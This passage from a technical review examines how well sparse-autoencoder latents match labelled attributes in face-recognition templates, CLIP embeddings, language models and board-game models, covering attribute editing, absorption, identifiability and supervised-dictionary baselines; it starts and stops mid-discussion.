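They did count the total number of active latents, which barely changed, typically falling by one or two. They conclude that only the named latent switched off and that the SAEs' codes are highly disentangled. The count doesn't show this, because the total would also fall by one if 100 latents switched off and 99 others switched on. In the AdaFace SAE with the beard, cap and bindi latents, the total was 942, give or take one, for all three groups of people, so replacing a bearded man with somebody wearing a bindi would barely change it either. The baldness latent comes from a TopK SAE, where another latent usually replaces one that drops out.

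The similarity between the templates provides a better test. Suppose that removing the beard had switched off the beard latent and left every other activation alone. This SAE reconstructs templates almost exactly, so the template would have changed by little more than the latent's own contribution, $z_j d_j$. To turn a template $x$ by an angle $\theta$, a change must have a length of at least $\lVert x\rVert \sin\theta$. The templates had an average length of 21.8, and the cosine was 0.73, so the change must have been at least

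$$21.8 \times \sqrt{1-0.73^2} \approx 14.9.$$

The latent's activation was only 1.67, below the average of about 1.95 for active latents in that SAE. Its direction would have to be about nine units long to produce such a change. A direction of length 1 would have left the cosine above 0.99, so other latents must have changed considerably.

However, they may have changed in strength without switching on or off. The total varies so little between people that most of the 942 latents may be active on nearly every face. If so, Rot et al. might be right that only one latent switched off, but the edit would still have altered much of the rest of the code. Comparing the full list of activations before and after the edit would show whether this happened.

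### Photographs at the extremes

Rot et al. also used other models to label the 256 photographs that activated each latent most and the 256 that activated it least. An age classifier trained on FairFace put 239 of the top photographs for "infants" in the 0–2 age group and the other 17 in the next group up. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis tool, classed 250 of the top photographs for "young male Asians" as Asian and 244 as male, but it classed only 172 of those for "bald white men" as White. For caricatures, excess weight and baseball caps, the team used CLIP, which largely separated the top photographs from the bottom ones.

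The test covers only the 256 photographs on which a latent fires most strongly, so a latent that fires on 10,000 could pass and still be wrong about most of them. A few people dominated some of the top sets. The 256 photographs for "bindi" showed only 41 people, and one person appeared in 92 of the photographs. For "dark hair", one person appeared in 106. Rot et al. consider their latents only marginally more tied to identity than a random set of photographs, based on an average of 144 people in the top sets and 196 in the bottom ones. That average hides cases like the bindi latent, which may partly respond to a few particular faces. This would help explain why it kept firing after the bindi was gone.

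### Finding latents from a written description

Todorov and colleagues replaced the examiners with CLIP, so a search can start from a phrase. They applied the method to four networks with different architectures and training data. For baldness, they used three prompts for it, such as "visible scalp", and three for its opposite, such as "thick hair", and took 1,024 positive and 1,024 negative examples from the two ends of the ranking. If latent $n$ fires on a share $r_n^+$ of the positive examples and $r_n^-$ of the negative ones, its selectivity is

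$$S_n = r_n^+ - r_n^-.$$

For each of the ten most selective latents, the team then collects the 10,000 photographs that activate it most, using only one per person, and keeps the latent if CLIP classifies at least 80% of the people as bald.

The 80% rule can reject latents that selectivity would wrongly accept. The positive examples for baldness are probably nearly all men, while many of the people with the thickest hair may be women. A latent for men would then be highly selective for baldness, but it would fail the 80% rule because most of the photographs that activate it most strongly would show men with hair. A latent for older bald men could still pass both tests. Even so, checking 10,000 different people is much more thorough than checking 256 photographs, and no single person can dominate the result.

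Todorov and colleagues then edited templates by adding the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$x'(\alpha) = \frac{x+\alpha d_n}{\lVert x+\alpha d_n\rVert}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, CLIP's confidence that the decoded face was bald rose by an average of between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the network. For four other concepts, the team also decoded the edited ArcFace templates with a second, independently trained decoder. CLIP's scores moved in the same direction with both decoders, so the effects are unlikely to be an artifact of one decoder.

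They also compared their method with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, two systems that edit pictures instead of templates. In each cell below, the first number is the rise in CLIP's confidence and the second is the cosine between the original and edited templates:

| Attribute | Latent direction | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
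| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

Each rise is the 90th percentile across combinations of image and network, so typical rises can be much smaller. Still, the rises are good evidence that the directions carry information about the attributes. "East Asian" was the hardest attribute to produce, perhaps because the relevant differences in appearance also help to tell people apart, so changing them moves the template further.

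The comparison is weaker evidence of whether the edited face still looks like the same person. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to the template, the cosine after the edit is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, or 0.93 at $\alpha=0.4$, no matter what the direction stands for. For the two picture editors, the cosine was measured after running the edited picture through the face network. Todorov and colleagues didn't run their own decoded pictures through the network, so those pictures might have lost more of the person's identity than the table suggests.

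They also do not report how much CLIP's score rises along random directions. They moved templates along every direction in each dictionary, but only to count verification errors. Random directions would probably not produce gains of 0.9. A harder comparison would be the direction found by subtracting the average template of the examples with hair from that of the bald examples. If this direction worked equally well, the edits would show that templates encode baldness, but not that the SAE was needed to find it.

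### Latents chosen with human labels

CLIP is used to pick the examples, approve the latents and judge the edited faces, so its own associations could affect every step. An experiment by Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests this risk is real. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on CLIP's image embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent pictures, and used the SAE to remove gender from those embeddings. They wanted a search for "burglar", for example, to return men and women in about the same proportions as in the whole collection.

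The team chose 16 latents in different ways. One method was to pick latents that correlated with CLIP's score for phrases such as "a photo of a male", and two others used the gender labels in CelebA and FairFace. Each latent's encoder weights define a direction, and they removed the 16 chosen directions from every embedding. The table shows the remaining imbalance in the search results, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the proportions match.

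| Choice of latents | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| CLIP scores | 0.165 | 0.346 |
| Labels, by a linear probe on the latents | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Labels, by difference in activation | 0.035 | 0.048 |

The latents chosen with CLIP scores made the imbalance worse, although switching them off directly reduced it slightly on CelebA, to 0.101. SCOUT's two rules are stricter than a plain correlation, so its latents may be better, but this result is a good reason to check them against human labels.

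The latents chosen with labels weren't purely about gender either. When Bărbălau and colleagues switched off the ones chosen by difference in activation, the ability to predict hair colour on CelebA collapsed. For the group with the worst results, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing. They suggest that such latents stand for "human and male" or "human and female", and therefore also carry general information about faces, including hair. The team therefore also combined the 16 directions into a single axis, weighted by a classifier trained on the gender labels. The classifier can cancel the shared part by giving the two kinds of latent opposite signs:

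$$(\text{human}+\text{male})-(\text{human}+\text{female})=\text{male}-\text{female}.$$

Removing this combined axis kept the hair-colour score at 0.752 and still lowered the imbalance to 0.079. Gender could therefore be recovered from a weighted group of latents, even though the individual latents mixed it with other things.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, did include a control with random latents. They trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for FairFace photographs. FairFace's labels then helped them find latents that fired often for one gender, age group or race and not for the others. They switched these latents off and measured how unevenly CLIP's search results were spread over the groups, with lower numbers meaning a more even spread:

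| Latents switched off | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.6 | 90.1 | 57.6 |
| Gender | 10.5 | 89.9 | 56.8 |
| Age | 9.2 | 72.7 | 63.0 |
| Race | 11.3 | 87.8 | 43.5 |

The age and race latents had clear effects on their own attributes. The gender latents had almost no effect beyond that of random latents, and the age latents reduced gender skew more than the gender latents did. An and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between age and gender in the data, and report that 40% of their 25 age latents were skewed towards one gender.

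Without the control, the gender latents would have looked effective. Gender skew was 18.8 before any intervention in what seems to be the same test, so most of the improvement seems to come from replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction loses many kinds of information. At the same setting, accuracy on an easy image-classification test fell from 99.5% to 59.1%.

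In their SAE trained on CelebA, one latent selected for "female" also responded to a hairstyle. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows a CLIP latent for which the CelebA images that activate it most strongly all have blond hair, while the network's own neurons respond to a mixture of things.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested facial expressions more directly in *Beyond SAEs*, using RAF-DB, a collection of faces labelled with seven emotions. For each emotion, they picked the five latents that best distinguished it from the others on training images and fitted a small classifier to them. They scored the classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Across SAE types and sizes, the average score was about 0.42 to 0.55 for CLIP and 0.38 to 0.44 for DINOv2. Guessing would average 0.14, because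 its score for each emotion equals that emotion's share of the images, and the seven shares add up to 1.

A few latents carry a good deal of information about expression, even though Choi and colleagues trained these SAEs on general photographs from ImageNet rather than a face dataset. Scores for a linear probe and a null dictionary would help show how good these results are.

### Which attributes have been tested

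Only studies of general image models have compared latents with human labels. Studies of face-recognition networks have used model-made labels at best.

| Attribute | Face-recognition networks | General image models |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Model-made labels (Rot et al.) | Human labels (An and colleagues) |
| Gender | Model-made labels (Rot et al.) | Human labels (An and colleagues, Bărbălau and colleagues) |
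| Race | Model-made labels (both studies) | Human labels (An and colleagues) |
| Expression | Model-made labels, smiling only (Todorov and colleagues) | Human labels (Choi and colleagues) |
| Baldness, eyeglasses | Model-made labels (Todorov and colleagues), edits (Rot et al.) | Not tested |
| Baseball caps | Model-made labels, edits (Rot et al.) | Not tested |
| Beards, bindis | Edits (Rot et al.) | Not tested |
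| Red cheeks, large forehead | Survey only (Rot et al.) | Not tested |
| Head angle | Estimated for 16 latents (Rot et al.) | Not tested |
| Lighting | Inspected by eye (Rot et al.) | Not tested |

Even where the right-hand column lists human labels, the studies mostly used them to choose latents, which they then judged by their effect on search results. Klotz and colleagues scored a whole dictionary against bird attributes, but no published study appears to have done this for faces, with either CelebA's 40 labels or measured head angles and lighting.

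Rot et al. came closest to studying pose, by checking whether their 16 latents were responding to it. They used a model to estimate the left-right angle of the head in the top and bottom photographs for each latent, and found no significant differences (the averages were 1.4 and 1.6 degrees). This makes it less likely that pose explains these latents, but the team had picked them because they seemed to show something else. A latent for heads turned to the left could easily exist among the tens of thousands that nobody examined. For lighting and background, they report only that they saw no pattern.

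Much of the material for a broader test already exists. *SEMASIA* provides ready-made representations of CelebA photographs with all 40 labels. It omits the positions of five facial landmarks, which would allow a rough estimate of head angle, but users can look them up by each photograph's identifier. Testing for lighting would require a laboratory collection such as Multi-PIE.

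## Why a labelled attribute may have no single matching latent

A linear probe may easily detect eyeglasses from face templates even though no latent in an SAE trained on those templates matches the label. The templates then contain the information, but the SAE divides it among latents in a way that doesn't match the label. Some of these divisions come from the training objective, so better labels wouldn't remove them.

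### Splitting and absorption

In splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with a property that has perfect labels, the first letter of a word. One SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B had a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. An SAE for faces might likewise have a latent for sunglasses and another for clear lenses, but none for glasses in general. To detect a split, the team trained a small classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding the second latent raises F1 sharply, that latent probably holds a missing part of the attribute. Splitting does little harm once researchers notice it, because they can group the latents again.

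Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent exists and appears to match the attribute. One latent that Chanin and colleagues examined had an F1 of 0.81 for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but made little difference once the team had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

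The equivalent for faces would be an eyewear latent that fires on all glasses except sunglasses, because the direction of the sunglasses latent already includes eyewear. If 200 of 1,000 people with glasses wear sunglasses, the eyewear latent has perfect precision, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. A researcher could easily mistake the missed cases for label errors.

Absorption can occur even when an SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the latent for the more specific one fired. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model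 SAEs they tested.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces both splitting and absorption to sparsity terms computed on one input at a time. Suppose eyewear and dark lenses have perpendicular directions, and a face with sunglasses has both at strength 1. With two separate latents, the usual penalty on total activation is $1+1=2$. A single latent pointing between the two directions reconstructs the face just as well, and the penalty is only $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the combined latent lets it represent the face with one of its $k$ allowed latents instead of two. For the 1,000 people with glasses, absorption lowers the total penalty from 1,200 to about 1,083.

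Their remedy is a penalty that compares latents across many inputs. For each pair of latents with similar directions, it adds up

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x z_i(x)^2}+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_x z_j(x)^2}.$$

In the glasses example, this sum is 45.8 for separate latents and 48.3 with absorption, so training now favours separate latents over absorption. The penalty shrinks as the two directions become less similar, so it has less effect on latents for unrelated attributes. Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked in a language-model SAE.

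### Merging and the case of blond hair

A dictionary can also merge attributes that often occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when an SAE has too few latents, and that the reconstruction term causes it rather than sparsity. They gave an SAE a single latent for two features. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the second feature was less likely when the first was present, the direction contained a negative amount of the second. In a small face dictionary, a latent for men might therefore include some of the direction for beards if beards had no latent of their own.

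Correlation alone doesn't make an SAE merge features. In the same experiment, the SAE separated merely correlated features when it had one latent for each feature. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, merging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, so changing the size reduces one problem but worsens the other. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but make merging more likely.

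Blond hair and gender are correlated in CelebA, though the dataset includes blond men and dark-haired women. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) trained a linear probe for blond hair on CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs, then looked for the SAE latents whose directions were closest to the probe's. They had trained the SAE on CLIP embeddings of photographs and their captions, with an extra penalty that encouraged each photograph and its caption to activate the same latents. They named each latent after the phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to its direction.

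In Kaushik and colleagues' SAE, the latents closest to the probe had names such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which they take as a sign that gender may influence the probe. The names from an ordinary SAE included "cactus" and "heron". They blame the naming step for these, because it works poorly when a latent responds only to pictures or only to text.

The names could also arise because the dictionary merges two attributes into one latent. Let $h$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors for blond hair and for women. A latent that merges them equally has the direction $(h+w)/\sqrt2$. Its inner product with a unit probe along $h$ is 0.71, so "blonde woman" would rank high even if the probe ignored gender. Changing the hair colour of men and women separately would show whether the probe, the latent or both depend on gender.

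### When two attributes always occur together

Blond hair and gender can be separated in principle because some photographs show one without the other. If two attributes always occur together, like the beards and glasses imagined earlier, and have the same strength $a$, their contribution to the template is

$$a f_1+a f_2=a(f_1+f_2).$$

Only the sum of the two directions affects the data, and infinitely many other pairs have the same sum. No reconstruction objective can identify the true pair, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If the strengths vary separately, the templates spread over a plane, but many pairs of directions in that plane can still reconstruct them equally well.

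A more general result applies even to attributes that are completely independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$, with $d>1$, whose joint density is a product:

$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i).$$

They prove that infinitely many one-to-one maps $g$ leave this distribution unchanged although

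$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every coordinate of $g(z)$ therefore mixes all the original factors, yet $g(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$. For example, if age and head angle are independent standard normal variables, then so are their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Either pair can describe the same photographs, so photographs alone cannot determine which pair people would call age and head angle.

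The theorem shows that success depends on assumptions about both the method and the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random starting points and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem may not apply to SAEs, because they assume sparsity. Its proof requires the factors to have a density, but a latent that is exactly zero on most photographs doesn't have one. Mixing the latents would also make the code less sparse. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives the classic result that a strict limit on the number of active features and a suitable linear dictionary determine the features up to rescaling.

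*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a similar result for SAEs. Two training runs will give nearly the same dictionary and activations if both reconstruct the data well, directions that occur together are distinct enough, and the data include enough combinations of features. The last condition fails if any two features always occur together.

Face attributes only partly satisfy these conditions. Most faces don't have glasses, so sparsity is a reasonable assumption for that attribute. But every face has an age and a head angle, and neither is usually zero, so sparsity is little help in separating the two.

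Even when two training runs learn the same dictionary, different latents may fire on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same inputs. They also trained pairs of TopK SAEs on DINOv2, with 40 active latents per image patch. After matching the dictionaries in each pair, they found that the sets of active latents had an average intersection over union of 0.52, or about 27 shared latents out of 40. Allowing negative activations and penalising overlapping directions raised the average to 0.59. Since F1 depends on which latents fire, a label could match a latent well in one run and its counterpart poorly in another, even if their directions were similar.

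### Age and head angle as curves

Age and head angle raise a further problem because they vary continuously. As a head turns, its template may move along a curve instead of a straight line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways an SAE can represent such a curve:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents fires at every point on the curve, and their relative strengths give the position.
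- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, and latents for different stretches rarely fire together.
- In dilution, many latents with overlapping stretches fire, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They call the second and third patterns tiling. In all three patterns, a yes-or-no label can understate how well the latents recover the attribute. Suppose head angles are spread evenly from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and each of six latents covers a different 30-degree range. For the label "facing left", each of the three latents on the left has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so its F1 is 0.50. A useless latent that fires on every face would score 0.67. The three left-hand latents together would score 1.

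If twelve latents each covered 15 degrees, even the best group of three would reach only 0.67. Capture does no better, because its latents fire at every angle and on-off scoring ignores changes in how strongly they fire.

Researchers could plot activation against angle, as with rendered faces. They could also predict the angle from one latent, then two, then more, and count how many they need before the error stops falling. Multi-PIE's cameras stood 15 degrees apart, so its photographs would suit a first version of this test, though they could not reveal finer divisions.

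Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution when they examined five types of SAE trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added latents one at a time and measured how much of each curve the group could reconstruct. The improvement levelled off only after they had added many more latents than the curve's dimensions would require. For calendar years, some latents fired for one year in every ten, apparently following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who examined only one of these latents would have missed that the group represented years.

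It is also difficult to find such groups without labels. Latents for neighbouring stretches may point in quite different directions, so comparing directions didn't group them reliably. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with statistics on which latents fire together or exclude each other. They fitted a model of the form

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. Positive values of $J_{ij}$ indicate latents that tend to fire together, as in capture, and strongly negative values indicate latents that exclude each other, as in shattering. For head angle, the recorded degrees would make this search unnecessary.

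These results come from text, and it has yet to be tested whether head angle forms such a curve in face templates. Peng and colleagues also dispute that curves require a different kind of feature. They show that ordinary features can form a curve if their activations are correlated, and that small sets of latents recover the curves for dates and colours. On this view, "slightly left" and "far left" could be two separate features. Either way, a label in degrees should be compared with a group of latents.

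### What recurs in other dictionaries

Separate training runs may tile the same curve differently. One SAE might cut the range of head angles at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and another at 15, 45 and 75. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the random seed.

The two runs on Llama 3 8B that shared 30% of their latents used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. On the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap. Even when they compared nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Older SAE designs with a penalty on total activation were more stable across runs than TopK SAEs.

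Peng and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26 to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation.

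The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, only 2% of the largest dictionary, so a small set of latents could recur across dictionaries while most of a large dictionary changed from run to run. These percentages also come from comparing decoder directions alone, whereas Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder weights to match. When Peng and colleagues compared the latents' activations instead, 60 to 66% persisted across sizes and 22 to 61% matched across datasets.

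Theory predicts that the recurring latents should stand for common features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the most common feature first. Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently good dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum covers the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. The theorem assumes the right sparsity and a varied enough dataset. In a face dictionary, a latent for smiling should then recur more reliably than one for bindis. The evidence from Paulo and Belrose supports this only partly. The latents that fired most often did recur in all nine runs, but many latents unique to one run fired more often than the shared ones.

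Peng and colleagues also predict that general features lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. With room for one eyewear latent, an SAE would learn a mixture that fires on all glasses. With room for two, it would learn one for sunglasses and one for clear lenses, and the general latent would disappear. With room for three, it could have both specific latents and the general one. The team observed this pattern for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on words with three different beginnings:

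| Latents in dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest one, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents was the main cause. This result is more encouraging than that of *A is for Absorption*, where changing size and sparsity did not eliminate absorption. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, while *A is for Absorption* studied activations at single words, so it isn't clear which result would carry over to faces. Anyone who fails to find a general eyewear latent should at least try a larger dictionary with more active latents before concluding that SAEs can't learn one.

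### Latents without a label

Even a list of several hundred attributes will leave most latents in a large dictionary unmatched. An unmatched latent may be noise, a fragment of a labelled attribute or a detector for one person. It may also track something nobody thought to annotate. For example, CelebA's 40 attributes don't include bindis, so a test with them would leave the bindi latent described by Rot et al. unmatched.

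In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding such properties. They review two large comparisons in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts specified in advance. In one, which covered 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents didn't outperform classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations. This is unsurprising, since a latent code contains no information that the activations lack and usually loses some. But researchers can't use a classifier for glasses to discover that bindis might also matter. SAEs have done better at open-ended tasks, such as finding which properties of a headline predict how many readers it attracts.

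By this argument, a low score on labelled attributes is a poor reason to discard an SAE that is meant for discovery. But an unmatched latent has to be tested before it counts as a discovery. One could write a description based on some of the photographs that activate the latent, then have annotators apply it to new photographs without seeing the activations. One could then compute F1 and make single-attribute edits as for any other label.

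Latents that don't recur in another training run can also be worth testing. One that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two runs responded to a recognizable pattern, abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

### What a match and a response allow one to conclude

The table applies only if the match on new photographs is well above a null dictionary's and the edits have changed the intended attribute. Finding latents that respond to an edit without matching the label requires recording the activation of every latent in the dictionary before and after each edit.

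| Matches label | Responds to edit | Reasonable conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The latent tracks the attribute in these photographs. | Edit related attributes to see whether it also responds to them. |
| Yes | No | The latent probably tracks something correlated with the attribute, such as age instead of beards. | Confirm that a linear probe responds to the edit. |
| No | Yes | The latent may cover part of the attribute, such as sunglasses or one range of head angles. It may also respond to a side effect of the edit, or the labels may be wrong. | Try groups of latents, correct some labels and repeat with another editor. |
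| No | No | This latent gives no evidence of the attribute. | Test other latents and groups, then a linear probe. |

If no latent or group of latents matches the attribute or responds to it, a linear probe can help show whether the network or the SAE is responsible. A failed probe is inconclusive because the network may store the attribute nonlinearly. If the probe succeeds, another dictionary might isolate the attribute, unless it always varies together with another attribute in the training photographs.

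## Known variables in language tasks, board games and proteins

Besides faces, researchers have compared SAEs with known names in sentences, the pieces on a chess board and database entries about proteins. Some of these labels are exact, and some describe variables the network needs for its task. This makes a poor SAE score harder to blame on the labels or the network than it is with faces.

### Building a dictionary from the labels

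In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used labels to build a dictionary directly and then compared SAEs with it. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three variables describe every such sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. Earlier research had found that the network relies on these variables for the task.

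The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each variable. It approximates the activation $a$ for the example sentence as

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{once}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{twice}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{Mary first}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over all sentences. To get the first vector, one averages the activations of all sentences in which Mary is the name that appears once, and subtracts $\bar a$. If a variable isn't linearly readable from the activations, its vectors shrink to zero as the number of sentences grows.

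Simple averages work here because the three variables are independent in the generated sentences, but face attributes rarely are. Suppose glasses add a vector $g$ to the template and wrinkles add $w$, and that 60% of people with glasses have wrinkles but only 20% of people without glasses do. The average templates of the two groups then differ by $g+0.4w$, so the "glasses" vector is partly a wrinkle vector. For such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares, which fits all the vectors at once to minimise the total squared error. This would separate $g$ from $w$ if both attributes were labelled, but without wrinkle labels it would give the same mixture as the averages.

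### A standard that an SAE could reach

A linear probe shows that a variable can be read from a model's activations, but not that a sum of a few directions can capture it. A supervised dictionary has the same form as an SAE's but is less flexible, because each of its vectors always has the same strength. So if the supervised dictionary performs well, an SAE could in principle perform equally well.

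The main test was an edit. To change Mary to Mike, one computes

$$a' = a - u_{\text{once}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{once}=\text{Mike}}$$

and puts $a'$ back into the network. The edit succeeds if the network predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from a real sentence about Mike. The supervised dictionary succeeded more than 80% of the time. Edits to the repeated name revealed little, since the network's prediction often matched even without an edit.

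An SAE may have several latents for Mary or none, so the team didn't require a particular one. For each sentence, they searched for the few latents to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to that of the Mike sentence. They also measured how much of the activation the removed latents accounted for, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by swapping a single latent, without representing the names and their order separately.

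The first results were poor. ReLU SAEs trained only on sentences from this task could edit the order and, to a small extent, the name that appears once. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents, and some replaced nearly the whole activation. These SAEs did no better than task-trained SAEs whose directions were frozen at random values.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) judged SAEs more favourably in the final version of the paper. They added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Both could be competitive with the supervised dictionary with only two latents changed per edit. But they trained these SAEs only on the task's sentences and set the TopK SAEs to three active latents, the number of variables in the task. Someone training an SAE on face templates doesn't know the right number. The SAEs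 trained on web text, which are closer to those people use in practice, still did badly.

The known variables also exposed two ways that SAEs can miss an attribute. First, at a point in the network where both names affect the answer, the SAEs found many latents for the name that appears once and few for the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues saw the same pattern across a wide range of SAE settings. They suspect that SAEs favour whichever variable has the larger vectors, and they reproduced the effect in artificial data. In a face dictionary, strong attributes such as gender might likewise crowd out weak ones such as glasses. Second, the SAEs tended to split the order of the names, which has only two values, over many latents with no clear meaning.

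### Extending the method to other models

This approach takes a lot of preparation because someone first has to identify which parts of the network use each variable. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated that step. It used gradients on 250 pairs of sentences that differ in one variable to estimate how much the answer would change if a given connection carried the activation from the other sentence. A single calculation gives estimates for every connection, whereas a direct test would need a separate run for each.

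Venhoff and colleagues also avoided training an SAE for every component of the network. Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. They took an SAE trained on this total, picked the active latents that pointed in roughly the same direction as a component's output, and refitted the latents' strengths by least squares. With refitting, the test needs less compute, but it also measures something different. It can show that the SAE has useful directions, but it gives less evidence about whether the latents activate at the right strength.

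The team tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B on a second task, continuing a repeated pattern. Edits with the supervised dictionaries succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three models. Edits with the SAEs succeeded much less often, though larger SAEs usually did better. In the clearest test on Gemma, changing 16 latents produced the right answer in 40 to 50% of cases.

Both methods date from 2024, and later evaluations have tended to cover more concepts instead of studying one task in depth. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The tests of half-frozen SAEs on Gemma described earlier used two of these measures.

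### Chess and Othello

In a board game, a program can work out every label from the list of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Although the models received only lists of moves, they predict legal moves very accurately, and linear probes can read the board position from their activations.

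Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting colours separately, so its 64 squares give 768 labels of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128 such labels. The activations have 512 numbers, like many face templates. The larger dictionaries have 8,192 latents, as in the study by Todorov and colleagues.

The first of the team's two metrics, coverage, is essentially one-to-one matching with an adjustable threshold:

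$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{j,\,t}\ F_1\big(\mathbf 1\{z_j>t\,z_j^{\max}\},\ g\big).$$

Here $G$ is the set of labels, $z_j^{\max}$ is the highest activation of latent $j$, and $t$ runs from 0 to 0.9. The second metric, board reconstruction, allows latents to share a label. For each label, the team found all the latents that were right at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that the piece was there whenever any of those latents fired, and computed F1 for the whole board.

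The two metrics can differ widely when several latents share a label, as the latents for sunglasses and clear lenses did in the earlier example. The best results for each game show how large the gap can be:

| Game and metric | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
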